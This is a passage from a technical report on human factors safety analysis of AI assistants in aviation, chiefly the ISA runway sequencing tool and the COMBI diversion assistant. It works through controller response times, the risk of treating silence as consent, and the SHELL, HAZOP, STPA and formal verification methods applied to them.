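A margin of 12 seconds looks comfortable, but it describes an average controller on an average occasion. To estimate how often the controller runs out of time, the team also needs the standard deviation of each step, which measures how widely individual times scatter around the average. Suppose these are 5 seconds for noticing, 3 for reading, 1 for checking and 1 for acting. If the steps vary independently, the squares of the standard deviations add up:

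> standard deviation of the total = √(5² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = √36 = 6 seconds

The 30-second limit is therefore two standard deviations above the average total of 18 seconds. If the total follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), it exceeds the limit about 2 per cent of the time.

If the controller is busy and takes ten seconds longer to notice the change, the average total rises to 28 seconds and the margin falls to 2 seconds, a third of a standard deviation. The controller then overruns on about 37 per cent of occasions, which is about sixteen times as often as before, although the margin has shrunk only by a factor of six.

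Some other assumptions change the result too:

| Assumption | Average total | Standard deviation | Overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, normal distribution | 18 s | 6 s | 2% |
| Ten more seconds to notice | 28 s | 6 s | 37% |
| All steps slow down together | 18 s | 10 s | 12% |
| Step times have a long tail on the slow side | 18 s | 6 s | 4% |
| Half the spread in noticing times | 18 s | 4.2 s | 0.2% |

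The 12 per cent figure is for the extreme case in which every step is slow on the same occasions. Assuming that the steps are independent is optimistic for a control tower, because a controller who is slow to notice the change is probably busy and may also be slow to check it. The true figure would lie between 12 per cent and the figure for independent steps.

The table uses gamma distributions because response times cannot be negative and usually include a few very long ones. A normal curve with an average of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 would have the controller notice the change before it appeared on about 12 per cent of occasions. Using gamma distributions with the same averages and standard deviations nearly doubles the overrun rate, to 4 per cent.

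In the last row, noticing contributes 25 of the 36 units under the square root, so making the change reliably noticeable helps far more than shortening the explanation. The team therefore has a better reason to revisit the arrows on ISA's strips, which some participants missed in the first simulations.

The design overruns the full period on 2 per cent of occasions, but it would not meet the earlier requirement that controllers know the new order within the first half of the period in at least 95 per cent of changes. With the original invented figures, noticing and reading together take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so controllers would meet the 15-second limit only about 80 per cent of the time.

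Averaging quiet and busy periods can hide the problem. If a quarter of the changes came in busy periods, the overall overrun rate would be about 11 per cent, but more than four in five overruns would happen when the controller was busy. This matters particularly for ISA, which controllers in the HAIKU trials said they would probably use when their workload was high, partly because constant use might erode their own skills. A team that timed them only in light traffic might therefore be testing ISA when they would prefer to work without it.

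### When silence counts as consent

An overrun in this calculation means that the controller has not finished all four steps when the time runs out. The consequences depend on which step they had reached.

If the controller has checked the change and agrees with it, silence correctly signals agreement, and they need no time to act. If the controller is about to reject the change, ISA puts it into effect anyway, perhaps just as they reach for the control. They then have to notice that the order is in force and undo it. The designers have to decide what a rejection does if it arrives a second late.

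The most serious case is when the controller has not noticed the change. ISA's order now has British Airways landing before KLM departs, while the controller still plans to let KLM go first. ISA only changes the planned order, so the controller can still catch the mismatch when preparing to clear KLM. But they would be relying on a last look at the traffic, as they had to before ISA was introduced. If they clear KLM onto the runway, British Airways may have to break off its landing.

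A log that recorded only the controller's objections would show all of these cases as accepted changes. A high acceptance rate in service would therefore be poor evidence that controllers agree with ISA. To distinguish agreement from inattention, the developers would need a sign that the controller had seen the change, such as an acknowledgement or eye-tracking data from a simulator.

Changing the rule so that silence means rejection would not solve the problem, because ISA would keep the old order even though British Airways was still approaching too fast for it. Requiring an explicit acknowledgement avoids treating silence as either acceptance or rejection, but it adds a task during the busiest moments, and people can learn to press a button without reading. A longer period would give the controller more time to notice, but aircraft keep moving while the controller decides. If the busy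 controller takes 28 seconds on average, the period would have to be 40 seconds to bring overruns back to about 2 per cent, and by then it might be too late to move KLM safely.

The team could use different rules for different changes. ISA might update the order automatically when the affected aircraft are still far away, and require an acknowledgement when one of them is about to enter the runway. The team would need to test in the simulator whether controllers could follow this mixed rule without getting confused.

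### Where the step times come from

The arithmetic is easy, but it can make guesses look like measurements. The software can record when the display changed and when the controller pressed a control, but not when the controller noticed or checked something. Eye tracking shows when the controller looked at a strip, but people can look at a number without taking it in, so the team might also pause to ask the controller to state the current order.

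Psychology offers rough estimates of how long a few steps take. Wang and Pinto describe Fitts' law, which predicts how long a person takes to reach a target on a screen. The time increases with the logarithm of the distance divided by the target's width, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The Hick–Hyman law predicts that people take longer to decide when they have more alternatives. A designer would be able to use these laws to compare two buttons or two menus, but not to estimate how long a controller needs to judge whether KLM can still depart.

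The other tasks in the tower are harder to allow for. Multiple resource theory holds that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, so listening to the radio should interfere less with seeing an arrow than searching another screen would. But Wang and Pinto also describe a "response selection bottleneck" theory, in which choosing one response blocks the choice of another. If so, a controller composing an instruction to one aircraft cannot decide about the runway order at the same time, however visible the arrow is. Step times taken from people doing one task at a time would therefore be too short.

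Wang and Pinto cite evidence that very low workload also degrades performance, so quiet periods are not always safe. They add that workload has no commonly accepted definition and that different measures of it often give conflicting results. A team should therefore report the traffic and radio conditions under which it measured task times, as well as a workload score.

*The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) treats operators of autonomous systems as "interveners" whose response time designers should measure and standards should address. It also proposes using generative AI to test procedures. This could help a team find missing steps in a diagram, but the team would still need to check any AI-generated step times against real controllers. Wrong assumptions about people's responses can persist until late in a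 programme, as those about Boeing 737 MAX pilots did.

### What a diagram leaves out

The team can only analyse the scenarios it draws. Ten points where events could go either of two ways give 1,024 possible paths, so the team has to choose which ones to draw. It will tend to choose situations that its members have experienced or can easily imagine. Including an operational user on the team improves the choice, but a new assistant may create situations that no controller has yet met.

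The number of diagrams also grows with the freedom of the AI system. In category 2B, the person and the system can exchange tasks during operation. If either could do each of six tasks, there would be 64 possible ways to divide them, before considering when the handovers happen. Many of these divisions would make no practical sense, but someone would have to rule them out.

Real work also departs from the order in the diagram. A controller may start checking the British Airways aircraft before ISA reacts, because the aircraft's speed already looks wrong on the radar. They may read half of the explanation, answer a pilot and come back to it. Controllers will develop unforeseen habits with the tool, and some of these will be improvements. The team should therefore treat the diagram as a prediction of how people will work and correct it after each round of simulations.

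Kirwan and colleagues say the diagrams produced several findings to add to those from the requirements review, such as the need for a short briefing about ISA when one controller takes over from another. But the team drew the diagrams alongside its SHELL analysis of failures, so the account does not show what the diagrams contributed on their own. The method makes sense, and the example of silence as consent shows that it can expose a design question, but it is unclear how much it adds to a good discussion with controllers.

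### Letting software search every path

Formal verification avoids relying on a limited choice of scenarios. An engineer describes the system and the user's task in a precise mathematical language and states a property that should always hold. Software called a model checker then explores every situation the description allows. If it finds a violation, it produces the sequence of events that leads to it. Wang and Pinto contrast formal proof, which covers all the conditions in the model, with simulation, which tests the system in chosen scenarios.

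A small model of ISA could record whether the controller's idea of the order matches the order in force, whether the controller is busy, has noticed the change or has finished checking it, and how much time remains. The property might be:

> ISA never puts a new order into effect while the controller still believes in the old one.

The model checker would almost immediately find a violation in which the British Airways flight speeds up, ISA recalculates, and the controller stays on the radio until time runs out. The checker needs only a model in which the controller can stay busy for long enough, not step times or probabilities.

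The engineer could then change the rule so that a new order takes effect only after the controller acknowledges it. The property now holds, provided that the model controller always reads the change before acknowledging it. If the engineer also lets the model controller acknowledge the change out of habit, without reading it, the violation returns. The proof depends on the engineer's assumptions about people, which the software cannot check.

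The main difficulty is modelling human behaviour. Wang and Pinto point out that engineers can model machines because they design them, and can model the environment from knowledge of the field. Human behaviour is considerably harder to formalise because it has psychological, social and neurological aspects. The ISA property is especially difficult to model because it concerns what somebody believes. Wang and Pinto discuss the difficulties of verifying such "epistemic" models, which represent what each party knows.

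The size of the model is another obstacle. Eight aircraft can use the runway in 40,320 different orders. A model that tracked one order for ISA and another for the controller would have more than 1.6 billion combinations before it included time or position. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by recording only whether the two orders agree. They can also avoid modelling the neural network by allowing ISA to propose any order at any time. A property that holds under this assumption also holds for the real network, but the checking software may report violations that the real network would never cause.

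A diagram takes less work than a formal model, at a few days, and is easier to discuss because a controller can point to a step and explain why it is wrong. Few controllers could do this with a formal model, so an error in how it describes their work may go unnoticed. A proof based on the wrong task is less useful than a rough diagram that describes the task correctly.

For a prototype such as ISA, it would make sense to draw the diagram first and formally verify only the small part where the order of events matters most: the timer, the acknowledgement, the rejection and any new proposal that arrives in between. These rules have few states and a clear property to check. The rest of the controller's work would be much harder to formalise, and the team would probably learn more about it by showing the diagram to another controller.

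## Testing the blueprint with the SHELL model

The blueprint of the British Airways resequencing shows a day when nothing has failed. ISA's connection to the display works, every aircraft has an electronic strip, and the same controller stays at the desk throughout. The review team changes one of these conditions and redraws the diagram to see what happens. The SHELL model helps the team choose what to change.

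### A person and four surroundings

The letters stand for software, hardware, environment and liveware. Software means the procedures and rules people work by as well as computer code, hardware is the equipment, environment covers outside conditions such as weather and traffic, and liveware means people. Noyes, in a chapter on human capabilities and limitations, describes one common drawing of the model as a cross, with one person in the central square and software, hardware, environment and other people in the squares around it. The analyst looks mainly at the edges where the central square meets the others. For example, a sound procedure may still demand more attention than a competent controller can spare.

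Edwards developed the SHELL concept in 1972 and Hawkins modified the diagram in 1975, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO SHELL Model* (2022), an entry in an online library of aviation safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) describes the model in its safety management manual. Kirwan and colleagues credit Hawkins alone and date the model to 1982, while Noyes cites a 1984 work by Hawkins. These dates probably refer to later publications of his version. SHELL is decades older than assistants such as ISA, and its diagram has no square for a machine that gives advice.

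### From a disturbance to a requirement

Kirwan and colleagues say that going through the sequence diagram step by step with SHELL makes it much simpler to identify hazards. They do not set out a formal procedure, but their published cases suggest one:

1. Choose an element, such as hardware.
2. Pose a disturbance, such as a technical failure that affects the sequence.
3. Redraw the blueprint with the disturbance in it, and ask what now passes between the controller and ISA.
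4. Find the point where somebody lacks information they need or can no longer control what happens.
5. Write a requirement that would restore the information or the control.

Redrawing the diagram requires the team to trace the effects of each failure as well as list it. Once the team has written "connection fails" on the diagram, for example, it has to delete the arrows from ISA to the display and account for every controller step that depended on them.

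Kirwan and colleagues published one ISA case for each element:

| Element | Disturbance | Consequence | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | An aircraft speeds up and the order changes; the controller follows ISA or disagrees | The controller and ISA may work to different orders | ISA adapts to the controller's actions, and the controller stays aware of ISA |
| Hardware | The connection between ISA and the display fails | Changes of order do not reach the controller | Reliable transmission, and a way for the controller always to know the state of the system and its connection |
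| Environment | Flight-school aircraft arrive unannounced | They have no automatic strip and no place in the sequence | ISA organises strips automatically, including those that controllers add by hand |
| Liveware | The order changes while one controller replaces another | The newcomer has to form a picture of the traffic at once | A short briefing about ISA in the handover checklist, and a sequence that a newcomer can understand immediately |

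### Three cases in which ISA keeps working

The resequencing case involves no failure. It counts as software because it concerns the procedure for changing the order. The team explored what happens when the controller follows ISA's suggestion and when the controller disagrees and triggers a different sequence. The resulting requirement is still closer to an aim than a specification, because "adapt" could mean many things. The designers would need to list the controller's actions that ISA can detect and decide how it should respond to each.

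Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) provide some of that list in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*. They report that ISA at Alicante receives clearances, confirmations of take-off and landing, and changes in an aircraft's status. They also report that the user can adjust the time separation between consecutive flights, whereas according to the requirements review the controller could not adjust the parameters behind the sequence. The two accounts may describe different versions. If the setting exists, it deserves its own drawing, because a controller who changes the separation to fix one pair of aircraft might reorder several others.

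ISA sequences only the current set of active aircraft. In the flight-school case, a training aircraft appears on the radar without a strip, so it is outside that set. Even if ISA's order is correct for the aircraft it includes, it may offer KLM a gap that the training aircraft is about to use. The controller has to notice the unexpected aircraft, create a strip and fit it into the order.

Automatic organisation of the strips would help with the last of these tasks, but not in the seconds or minutes before the strip exists, when the numbers on the other strips look complete. The display could, for example, warn the controller that an aircraft near the runway has no place in the sequence. The designers would also have to decide what happens if ISA's sorting moves the training aircraft after the controller has promised it a particular slot.

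The problem of silence recurs at handover. An outgoing controller may have doubts about a proposed change but leave the decision to the newcomer. Unless somebody mentions it, the newcomer will not know that a decision is pending, and the period for objecting will run out without a response from either controller. A useful briefing would therefore cover whether ISA is on, whether a change is waiting for an answer, and which suggestions the outgoing controller has rejected. These items are illustrations, since Kirwan and colleagues call only for "a short briefing".

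A briefing can also go out of date while the controllers are speaking, so the screen has to provide some of the information. Venditti and colleagues divide ISA's information into levels by how long a controller should need to absorb it. An overview of expected traffic should take less than 5 seconds, and the immediate reason for a change less than 10. A log of the session's changes, intended partly for briefing the next shift, should take between one and five minutes. These are design targets, not measured times, but they suggest that a newcomer who arrives in the middle of a resequencing would have time for the first two levels but not for the log.

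According to the same account, ISA explains only those changes in the aircraft sequence that did not result from a controller's explicit action or from an aircraft finishing its landing or take-off. This suits a controller who stays at the desk and knows what they did, but one who takes over may find no reason on the strip for a sequence that a colleague imposed.

### The lost connection in detail

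The lost connection is the most dangerous of the four cases to overlook because the screen can look normal. Kirwan and colleagues write both that changes do not reach the display and that the calculation is not updated, which could be separate failures. The example below uses invented times and assumes that ISA keeps calculating and only the connection to the display has failed.

| Time | Event | ISA's order | Order on the screen |
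|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The connection fails | Ryanair, KLM, British Airways | Ryanair, KLM, British Airways |
| 30 s | British Airways speeds up | Ryanair, British Airways, KLM | Ryanair, KLM, British Airways |
| 60 s | The period for objecting ends | Ryanair, British Airways, KLM (now in force) | Ryanair, KLM, British Airways |
| 90 s | The connection returns | Ryanair, British Airways, KLM | Ryanair, British Airways, KLM |

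The screen is still right for the first 30 seconds, although nothing supports it any more. It is then wrong for a minute but looks the same. An unchanged number normally means that the order has not changed, so the controller has no reason to check it and may plan KLM's take-off around a gap that is closing. The controller might still notice the fast British Airways aircraft on the radar, but the strips would conflict with that evidence.

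ISA's rule about silence makes this worse. If the clock runs inside ISA, the controller loses the right to object to a change that the display never showed. The published descriptions do not specify where the clock runs. A safe design would start the clock only after the display confirmed that it was showing the change, and would treat any change that arrived after a reconnection as a new proposal.

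*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* quotes Charles Billings's principle for such cases: "automation should not be allowed to fail silently". Kirwan and colleagues' requirement that controllers always have a way to know the state of the connection follows the same principle. They also conclude that controllers should not rely too heavily on ISA. This is reasonable advice for a training course, but it doesn't help a controller decide when to distrust a screen that looks the same as usual.

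The simplest of several ways to meet the requirement is to display the connection status, which Venditti and colleagues report on the electronic strips at Alicante. They do not explain how the indicator works or whether the SHELL analysis led to it. The main risk is designing an indicator that relies on ISA to report a fault. If the connection fails, the report cannot arrive and the indicator will keep showing "connected". The display itself therefore has to detect when messages stop arriving.

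To make that possible, ISA could send the display a short message every second, even when the order has not changed. (ISA already receives aircraft positions every second.) This and the remaining safeguards are illustrations, which the ISA publications do not describe. The designers would then have to choose how many missing messages should trigger a warning. If one message in a hundred went missing at random, the choice would look like this:

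- A warning after one missing message would produce about 36 false alarms an hour.
- A warning after two in a row would produce one about every 2.8 hours.
- A warning after three in a row would produce one about every 280 hours.

Waiting for three messages delays the controller by only a couple of seconds and removes nearly all the false alarms. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so a team would have to measure the losses before settling on three.

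A time stamp would let the controller see how old the order is. It should give the time of the aircraft positions behind the order, because ISA can calculate an order from old positions and send it over a working connection, and a status indicator would not show this. But a busy controller has to read the stamp and compare it with the clock. ISA's standard explanation provides a weaker clue by stating when an aircraft is expected to use the runway. If that time passes and the aircraft is still in the air, the controller can tell that something is wrong, but by then it may be too late to help.

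The display could also remove the numbers altogether. This is the surest way to stop controllers from following a stale order, but it also takes away their plan without notice, perhaps in heavy traffic. A brief interruption would make the whole sequence blink off and on.

A combination seems best. The team might write:

> If the display has received no valid order for three seconds, it marks every sequence number as out of date and shows the time of the last order. After 30 seconds it removes the numbers.

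An aircraft on approach at 140 knots covers about 2.2 kilometres in 30 seconds, so the team would need controllers to judge whether an order that old is still useful. The team would also have to cut the connection without warning in a simulator to check whether controllers notice when the numbers are marked as out of date.

The standard SHELL diagram might not have led anyone to this case. The *ICAO SHELL Model* entry notes that the diagram leaves out hardware-hardware and software-hardware interfaces because they lie outside human factors. A failed connection between ISA and a screen is a failure at one of these interfaces. The HAIKU team found the human problem by following the failure as far as the controller, which is a good reason to use SHELL together with the sequence diagram.

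The published cases also disturb only one element at a time. If the connection failed during a handover, the person taking over would not remember how the order had developed and would have even less reason to suspect the numbers. Four disturbances make six pairs, so a team could discuss every pair, though perhaps not draw them all.

### What "resilience" means here

The resilience analysis in HAIKU's process covers only known kinds of failure. In the lost-connection case, a design is resilient if the controller finds out quickly and can run the sequence without ISA.

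Resilience engineering uses the term "resilience" more broadly. *The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility* (Henneberry, Ziakkas et al., 2026), a review of air taxis and other new kinds of air transport, describes resilience as a capacity to adapt. This capacity involves anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning, and it matters in routine work as well as in emergencies. On this view, people keep a system safe partly through small everyday adjustments, so an analyst needs to study how work succeeds as well as how it fails. The review draws on theory and policy documents, without operational data, so it clarifies the concept but does not show that the broader approach makes aviation safer.

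In the flight-school case, the traffic surprises the controller but not the review team, which had anticipated it and could write a requirement for it. Resilience engineering also covers how the controller copes with an event that nobody on the team had imagined. That depends on things no single SHELL case covers, such as whether controllers who use ISA every day can still work out a sequence quickly in their heads. HAIKU's process leaves some room to examine this in its last stage, after the system enters service. The narrower meaning is adequate for reviewing a prototype, provided nobody takes a completed "resilience analysis" as evidence that the system can handle the unexpected.

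### Wrong advice, missing cases and unranked risks

In all four published cases, ISA's advice is as good as its information allows. The problem is that the advice does not reach the controller, omits an aircraft that ISA has no record of, or is hard for the people involved to follow or agree with. None of the cases covers a wrong suggestion caused by an error in the learned model.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes ISA as a neural network, but Venditti and colleagues' more detailed account describes two separate steps. A machine-learning model called XGBoost estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation program then finds the order that lets the last aircraft finish with the runway as early as possible. Suppose the model predicts that a British Airways aircraft will land in 150 seconds when it will really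 take 110. The optimiser may then mistakenly fit a KLM departure into a gap that does not exist. The estimate will probably improve as the British Airways aircraft gets closer, but ISA might correct the order only after the KLM aircraft has lined up.

The team could file this error under software, because a program made it, or under hardware, because ISA is part of the equipment. It could also choose environment, if unusual traffic caused the model's mistake, or liveware, if the developers chose poor training data. Whichever it chooses, none of the four categories prompts the team to ask what happens when ISA is confidently wrong and everything else is normal. Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds prompts such as "Drift" and "Overconfidence" to another method, HAZOP. A SHELL team could similarly add the AI system as an element of its own.

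The HAIKU project may well have covered wrong advice elsewhere, since Kirwan and colleagues present the four cases as examples and also applied HAZOP to ISA. CORDIS lists a separate report on the performance of HAIKU's AI models, including their prediction accuracy, but accuracy figures alone would not show whether a controller could recognise in time that the 150 seconds was wrong. A report on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the whole system that contains the AI before concentrating hazard analysis on the AI itself, and warns that operators may have to diagnose the AI's faults. SHELL suits the whole-system analysis well, but to address the warning about diagnosis, the team also needs to know how the AI can fail, which SHELL does not show.

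The model also has no rule for when to stop looking for disturbances. A blueprint with eight steps and four elements has 32 combinations, each with several possible disturbances. A team could use a grid to record which combinations it has considered and see which remain, although it could fill the whole grid and still miss a disturbance.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many problems they had both missed. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found half of all the problems, there are about 20 in total, and the teams have found 16 of them, which leaves about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is likely to be too low because both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, but making one would be more informative than stopping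 when the teams run out of ideas.

Finally, SHELL does not rank the problems it finds. To decide which to fix first, the team has to estimate both how often each problem would occur and how likely the controller is to recover from it. Suppose ISA changes the order 30 times a day and the controller runs out of time on 2 per cent of those changes, which makes about 219 overruns a year. Suppose also that the connection fails twice a year, each time for long enough to hide one change. The overruns are far more frequent, but after most of them the new order is on the strip, where the controller can still notice it, while a hidden change leaves nothing on the screen to notice.

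## Searching for failures with HAZOP and STPA

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, gives a team a fixed list of failures to try out on the blueprint, which SHELL does not. The list consists of a few short words that the team applies to every step. STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, starts instead with the accidents the team wants to prevent. The team then looks for commands, approvals or advice that could lead to them.

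### HAZOP, from pipes to people

Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* credits Trevor Kletz with developing HAZOP in the chemical industry in the 1970s. The team divides a drawing of the chemical plant into sections and writes down what each section should do, for example "the pump moves acid from the tank to the reactor". It then combines this intention with guidewords. "No" means no flow, "more" means too much flow, and "reverse" means flow from the reactor back into the tank.

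The procedure's main advantage is that it is mechanical. An engineer who designed a pump to push liquid forwards has little reason to imagine it flowing backwards. If "reverse" is on the list of guide words, somebody has to explain why backward flow cannot happen or what would stop it.

In the human factors version, a step in the task replaces the pipe, and information or instructions replace the liquid. The team records each deviation, the step and guideword that produce it, its possible causes, its consequence, any existing safeguard and the action the team recommends. The table illustrates this for the step "ISA shows the new sequence", in which British Airways moves ahead of KLM. It does not contain HAIKU's findings.

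| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The new order never appears | The connection to the display fails | The controller plans KLM's take-off on the old order | Connection status on the strips | Make the display itself mark an old order as out of date |
| Late | The new order appears 10 seconds after ISA starts the clock | Slow network | The controller has 20 seconds to object instead of 30 | None known | Start the clock when the display confirms the change |
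| Other than | A plausible but wrong order appears | Number on the wrong strip, or a wrong landing-time prediction | The controller follows it | One-line reason; radar | Test whether controllers catch wrong orders planted in a simulation |
| Reverse | ISA moves British Airways ahead of KLM, then back again | The predicted gap is close to the limit | The controller keeps rechecking, or stops reading the changes | None known | Require a clear margin before changing the order back |

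The "no" row repeats the lost connection that the HAIKU team found with SHELL, but the other rows add to that finding. With the invented step times from the blueprint, a message that arrives 10 seconds late causes an overrun about 37 per cent of the time, the same as a controller who is busy for those 10 seconds. ISA's own log would show a full 30-second period in both cases.

The guide word "other than" covers two faults that need separate entries in a real study. The display may put the number on the wrong strip, which software can detect by comparing what ISA sent with what the screen shows. ISA may also predict the landing time wrongly, which this comparison can't detect because the screen will match what ISA sent even though the order is wrong.

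The column for existing safeguards needs the most scepticism. A team could write "the controller monitors the traffic" in every row, and this would often be true, but it makes one person the safeguard against every failure, including failures that make the person less likely to look. For example, a controller who relies on the strips may check the radar less often. The team should accept monitoring as a safeguard only if it can say what sign of the failure the controller would see, and preferably if controllers have noticed that sign in a simulator.

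The time a HAZOP takes is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the number of guidewords. A blueprint with 8 steps and 7 guidewords has 56 combinations, which would take 4 hours and 40 minutes at 5 minutes each. A more detailed one with 25 steps and 10 guidewords has 250 combinations and would take nearly 21 hours, or about three and a half days of six-hour sessions. Both fit within the one to five days that Kirwan and colleagues estimate for each of their analyses. Many combinations make no sense and take only seconds, but the team has to stay focused through all of them.

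### The HAZOPs that HAIKU's teams held

The FOCUS, COMBI and ISA teams all held HAZOPs. Kirwan reports that the pilots and controllers who took part had already used the assistants in simulations, so they could draw on experience as well as a diagram when judging a deviation.

Kirwan and colleagues applied both HAZOP and SHELL to ISA but published only the SHELL results, without explaining why. CORDIS lists a report on how HAIKU's approach to safety, human factors and security performed in the use cases, and the owners of the use cases were due to receive interim reports after 12 and 24 months. Any detailed HAZOP tables would belong in these reports. The published papers establish only that the sessions took place and who attended. A designer of a similar assistant would also want to know how many deviations the ISA team examined, and whether it found the risk of wrong advice that is missing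 from the SHELL cases.

### Mapping failure modes onto each interaction

Kirwan thinks that teams can already use HAZOP, SHELL and STPA on human-AI systems, but that they lack a model of how the AI can fail and knowledge of how people and AI fail together. For example, the HAZOP guideword "other than" prompts a team to consider that ISA's order might be wrong, but doesn't help them work out when or why.

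Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a more specific list. They work for Synoptix, a British company, and "left shifting" means moving the analysis to an earlier stage of design. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activity as a diagram with a lane for each party.
2. Mark every point where information passes between a person and the machine.
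3. Apply a generic list of failure modes to each of these points.
4. Rewrite each failure mode in terms of the particular application.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The diagram resembles HAIKU's task blueprint. It gives the person and the machine separate observe-orient-decide-act loops, which may run at very different speeds.

Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of prompts for an AI system that gives information to a person. One concerns what the person intends to do with the output, and whether this amounts to use, misuse, abuse or disuse. The other contains six questions about the machine's behaviour. Applied to ISA, they might read:

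- *Accuracy:* how often does ISA suggest a workable order?
- *Bias:* does it consistently misjudge one kind of aircraft?
- *Variability:* does it give the same order for the same traffic?
- *Stability:* can a tiny change in one aircraft's speed alter the order?
- *Uncertainty:* does it take account of doubtful data, and show how sure it is?
- *Robustness:* does its advice get worse gradually in unusual conditions, or suddenly?

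The stability question explains the "reverse" row in the HAZOP table. Suppose KLM needs a gap of 90 seconds, and ISA predicts gaps of 92, 88, 91, 89 and 93 seconds. A rule with a single 90-second threshold would change the order four times, although consecutive predictions never differ by more than 4 seconds. Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis, the use of different thresholds in the two directions, as a remedy for this kind of instability. If ISA removed KLM from the gap below 90 seconds but put it back only above 100, the order would change once. The drawback is that KLM would sometimes wait when it could have gone.

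The worked example is an AI system that recommends changes to a runway schedule. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a chance to land it earlier was missed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the controller "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario". In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI system each work out where to insert it in the sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

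Larwood and colleagues list three specialised failure modes for the moment when the controller looks at the recommendation: it keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long. They identify two possible causes of the failure to understand, which are data near the edge of what the system can handle and a sequence that changes with small changes in its input. A controller who does not understand the recommendation may fall back on their own judgement, which removes the benefit of the AI. If this happens repeatedly, they may start to ignore the system altogether (disuse). They may also follow the recommendation without understanding it (misuse).

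The tracing is the most useful part because it connects a technical property to something a person does. A data scientist who measures the network's stability and a human factors specialist who sees controllers ignoring the tool might not realize that their findings are related. With both on one diagram, the developers can consider fixing the model before giving controllers more training.

One suggested mitigation is to monitor operators for unusual patterns in the recommendations they accept. This would work in the example, where the controller makes an explicit choice, but it would work badly for ISA, which treats silence as acceptance.

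The paper shows that the method can produce a coherent chain of causes and effects, but it does not validate the method. Larwood and colleagues say that the example does not describe a real air traffic control system, and they report no trial with controllers and no comparison with HAZOP or another method. They also give no fixed procedure for the tracing, which they consider specific to each system. They acknowledge that their list of questions is incomplete. Two of the three failure modes printed for the example concern whether the controller can understand the output in time, which none of the six questions about machine behaviour covers. An analyst thought of them without a prompt from the list, so the result still depends on who does the analysis.

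### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA. It treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability, because an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies the method to an AI control system. It lists design errors, human decisions and management, as well as broken components, among the causes that STPA covers.

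*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) sets out the four steps of the method. The illustrative analysis below applies them to a diversion assistant such as COMBI.

In this analysis, the losses to prevent are injury to people and loss of the aircraft. A hazard is a system state that could lead to either. During a diversion, one hazard is that the aircraft is flying towards an airport where it cannot land safely. Another is that it no longer has enough fuel to reach a suitable airport.

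The team **models the control structure** by drawing who directs whom and what information comes back. The crew direct the aircraft, which reports its position and fuel. COMBI recommends airports to the crew, who can change its priorities or ask for its reasons. Air traffic control and the airline also belong in the drawing, since either can affect where the aircraft goes. STPA uses "controller" for any person or machine that directs something, so here the crew and COMBI are both controllers. Each has a "process model", its picture of the current situation. COMBI's includes airport details, weather, the aircraft's characteristics and remaining fuel, and the passenger manifest.

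**Find the unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Example for a diversion assistant |
|---|---|
| Provided when it should not be | COMBI recommends an airport whose only runway has just closed |
| Not provided when needed | COMBI recommends nothing after the destination and the planned alternate have both closed |
| Too early or too late | COMBI recommends the nearest suitable airport when the aircraft no longer has the fuel to reach it |
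| Too long or too short | COMBI keeps recommending an airport after the weather there has become too bad for landing |

The team writes each one as a sentence that names the controller, the type, the action and the context, and links it to a hazard. Context is essential because hardly any action is unsafe in all circumstances. In the last example, the recommendation was correct when it first appeared, so a test that compared COMBI's first answers with an expert's would not reveal the problem.

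Whether a recommendation counts as a control action is debatable, since the crew make the decision. The 2022 analysis of the neural-network system avoids this problem by including unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands. A team that considered only commands would have to examine the crew's choice of airport and treat COMBI's advice as one of the causes of that choice.

The team then builds loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. COMBI might recommend the closed airport because the closure notice has not reached its data. Or it might have the notice but weigh the closure against passenger connections instead of excluding the airport. The crew might then accept the recommendation because they do not know the airport, and because checking it would take up the time COMBI was supposed to save. Good advice can also fail to take effect, for example if the crew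 choose a suitable airport but enter the wrong one into the flight computer.

The team can derive a requirement from each scenario. For example, it might require COMBI to exclude every airport whose runway status it cannot confirm. But when fuel is short, an airport that is probably open is better than none, so it may be safer to keep such airports on the list and show the crew when COMBI last received their status. STPA links either requirement to the hazard it is meant to prevent, but the team still has to choose between them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists this traceability among the method's advantages.

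In an STPA example from Kopeikin and colleagues, an operator approves plans for a fleet of drones. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. In the loss scenario, the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. This is essentially the problem of the runway schedule that keeps changing, which Larwood and colleagues found by working forwards from an unstable output rather than backwards from a late approval.

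### How HAIKU used STPA on COMBI

dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, describe the development of HAIKU's diversion assistant. They define the system under study as the crew and the AI together. If they had treated the crew as a fixed part of the surroundings, they could only have adapted the assistant to the pilots. With both inside the system, they could compare different ways of dividing the roles.

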